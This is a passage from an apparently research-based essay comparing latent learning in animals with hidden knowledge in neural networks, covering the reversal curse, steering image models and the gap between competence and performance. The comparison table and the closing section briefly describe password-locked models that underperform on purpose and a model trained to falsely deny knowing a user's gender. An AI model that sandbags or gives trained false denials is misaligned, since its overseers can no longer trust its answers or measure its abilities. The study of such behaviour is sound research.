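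The chatbots are harder to classify, because predicting the descriptions did not require the model to write German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations may have been enough, even if the model had to follow two, and that scores in such studies are usually low. In the two example sentences, the associations run forwards, from Latent AI to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German, so the model would not have had to reverse either.

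*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) may be a harder case for that reply. GPT-4o was trained first on facts about invented chatbots and then on examples of their replies, and it could infer which chatbot had produced them. This inference goes from behaviour to name, so the reversal curse would predict failure if the earlier facts always put the name first. But the effect did not appear for every behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky when asked.

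A model can also reach a correct inference through a process that is not sensitive to truth. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five language models that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. This mechanism links concepts that occur together, whether or not they are related. If everyone from one town in the training text happened to play chess, such a model might well claim that a newcomer plays chess too. Tests of unstated facts therefore need some questions for which association gives the wrong answer.

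These studies suggest that latent learning in networks is limited rather than absent. Networks can infer unstated facts that help them predict their training data, and can sometimes use those facts in new tasks. They have much more trouble with an arbitrary fact when the new task requires them to recall it in a direction, or use it in a way, that they never practised. Nobody has established exactly where the limit lies, and most of the large models in these experiments are several generations old.

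### Image models with hidden abilities

A network may also acquire an ability before its usual prompts can bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties that it could recombine.

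At intervals during training, the researchers tried three ways of getting the right image. They used an ordinary prompt, exaggerated the colour in the prompt, or steered the model by adding the direction for "blue" to the vector that carries the prompt through the network:

h′ = h + k·b

Here h is that vector, b is the direction and k sets how strongly to push. Exaggerating the colour meant, for example, changing the requested red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

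Across five training runs, steering and exaggerated prompts began to work consistently after about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. Steering did not work before about 6,000 steps, which is good evidence that adding "blue" does not by itself supply the ability to draw a small blue circle. The tests did not change the model's weights, so it can't have learned from them.

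Park and colleagues then took the part of the finished network that processes the prompt and put it into the network's earlier versions. When the finished network responded to ordinary prompts, this transplant made earlier versions respond too, starting from about the stage when steering had begun to work. The later training therefore seems to have taught the network mainly to connect prompts with abilities it already had.

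They found a similar gap with photographs of faces. The training set lacked women with hats, and the model still could not produce them from ordinary prompts after two million steps. Steering produced them from around 500,000 steps. The researchers caution that most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic images. Their claim that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly is a hypothesis.

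They describe the gap as one between competence and performance, the same distinction psychologists draw between learning and performance. In both the mice and the image models, the usual test exaggerated the differences in learning. The mice reached expert level sooner, and at more similar times, when tested without the spout. The image models acquired the hidden ability at about the same time in every run but differed greatly in when, or whether, they showed it under ordinary conditions.

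The gap probably has different causes in the two cases. Kuchibhotla and colleagues attribute the gap in the mice to weakened inhibition, whereas the image network had not yet learned how to use the prompt. The tests also differ, because removing the spout gave the mice no information about which tone to ignore, but a researcher must already know what is missing from the picture to steer the network towards "blue".

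In grokking, a network fits its training examples, then much later begins to answer new ones correctly, often abruptly. Measures of its internal structure suggest that useful representations build up gradually before the jump. Park and colleagues distinguish this from their results, because in their image models the ability appeared suddenly even when they looked beyond the models' usual outputs. They also tested unfamiliar combinations, whereas studies of grokking usually test new examples of the same kind as the training data, such as further sums in modular arithmetic. A partly formed representation counts as latent knowledge only if an intervention or other test can already use it to get the right answer.

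### Networks and animals compared

The table lists these experiments alongside the earlier ones. "Used" means that the information affected what the system did, not just that an observer could decode it.

| System | Rewarded or trained during learning | What blocks expression | What releases it | How fast | Could the test teach it? | Shown to be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-fed rats | No food, perhaps small rewards such as leaving the maze | No reason to hurry | Food | By the next run | Only slightly, judging by the always-fed rats | Yes, in avoiding dead ends |
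| Rabbits with a silenced red nucleus | Tones paired with air puffs | A drug between memory and eyelid | The drug wears off | At once | No, since the cerebellar group had to start from nothing | Yes, in blinking |
| Mice at the spout | Water for licking at the target | Water within reach | Removing the spout | Within the session | Unlikely, since neither tone led to water | Yes, in ignoring the foil |
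| Networks with codebooks or reversals | Predicting the training text | No practised route from question to fact | The original text in the prompt | At once | Yes, the prompt contains the fact | Only with the text present |
| GPT-3.5 with City 50337 | Predicting distances | Nothing, nobody had asked | A direct question | At once | No, the question contains no clue | Yes, in naming local food |
| Image models | Drawing three of four combinations | Prompts not yet connected to the ability | Steering or an exaggerated prompt | At once, after about 6,000 training steps | Unlikely, since steering failed earlier | Yes, in the image |
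| Password-locked models | Good answers with the password, poor ones without | Training to answer poorly | The password or fine-tuning | At once, or often after one example | Not from one example | Yes, in solving problems |
| Model hiding the user's gender | Suitable advice and false denials | Trained denial | A prefilled reply | At once | No, the prefill omits the gender | Yes, in health advice |

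A rat can learn on every run, so a sudden improvement after food is introduced is evidence that it had learned earlier. A network with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a question and gives any answer immediately, so speed is informative only when researchers retrain it. The measure of speed is then the number of training examples it needs to improve. If researchers use a prompt instead, they need to check whether its text revealed the answer, because a prompt can do this and a rat's food could not.

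Animal experiments have the advantage of showing that an animal uses what it has learned, as when a rat avoids a dead end or a finch shifts its pitch. Probes and brain recordings alone can't show that learned information is used, but steering an image model can, because the intervention changes the picture.

Lampinen and colleagues describe latent learning as an important gap between natural and artificial intelligence. Their account of the animal evidence is somewhat too favourable, because their example is rats that pass food and water while wanting neither, the design that gave contradictory results in Croake's review. The late-fed rats provide better evidence, but they ran one route to one box, while the artificial agents had to find objects they had never sought. Buxton's rats, which found their way to a box that had not been their goal, are a fairer comparison. There is therefore some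 evidence for the gap, but less than is usually claimed.

### Knowledge never called for and knowledge trained out of sight

A network trained to deny knowing who taught Aristotle may give the same useless answer as one that has never had to say who taught him. Training suppresses the answer in the first network, and a researcher can try to undo this with a prefill, noise or further training. The second network may have no suppression to undo, so the researcher can instead ask about the fact in the direction the network learned it, or include the original text in the prompt.

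When Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the facts it had unlearned, it recovered most of the others. Lampinen and colleagues trained their network on 19,800 reversals, but it still did not produce the remaining 200. If the network had stored those 200 and only their output was blocked, the training should have helped to remove the block. The networks and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that the network was not suppressing reversals it had stored.

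None of the animal experiments trained an animal to conceal what it knew. The drugs given to the rabbits and finches kept them from expressing what they had learned, which is more like preventing a network from choosing a token than training it to lie. Extinction is somewhat closer to training a network to lie, because the rat learns to stop responding, but it stops because the food is actually gone. The animal evidence is therefore most useful for understanding how information can stay unused, and is little help in predicting how durable a trained denial will be.

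For a chat model, one practical check is to test the version from before its developers trained it as an assistant. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) does this for grammar in many languages, using

gap = accuracy when measured directly − accuracy when the model states its judgement

A positive gap means that the model has grammatical knowledge that does not show in its answers when it is asked. The gap was already positive in the base models, and its size there predicted its size after assistant training fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.603), so assistant training can't be the only cause. Part of the gap may arise because base models have had little practice answering questions in this format.
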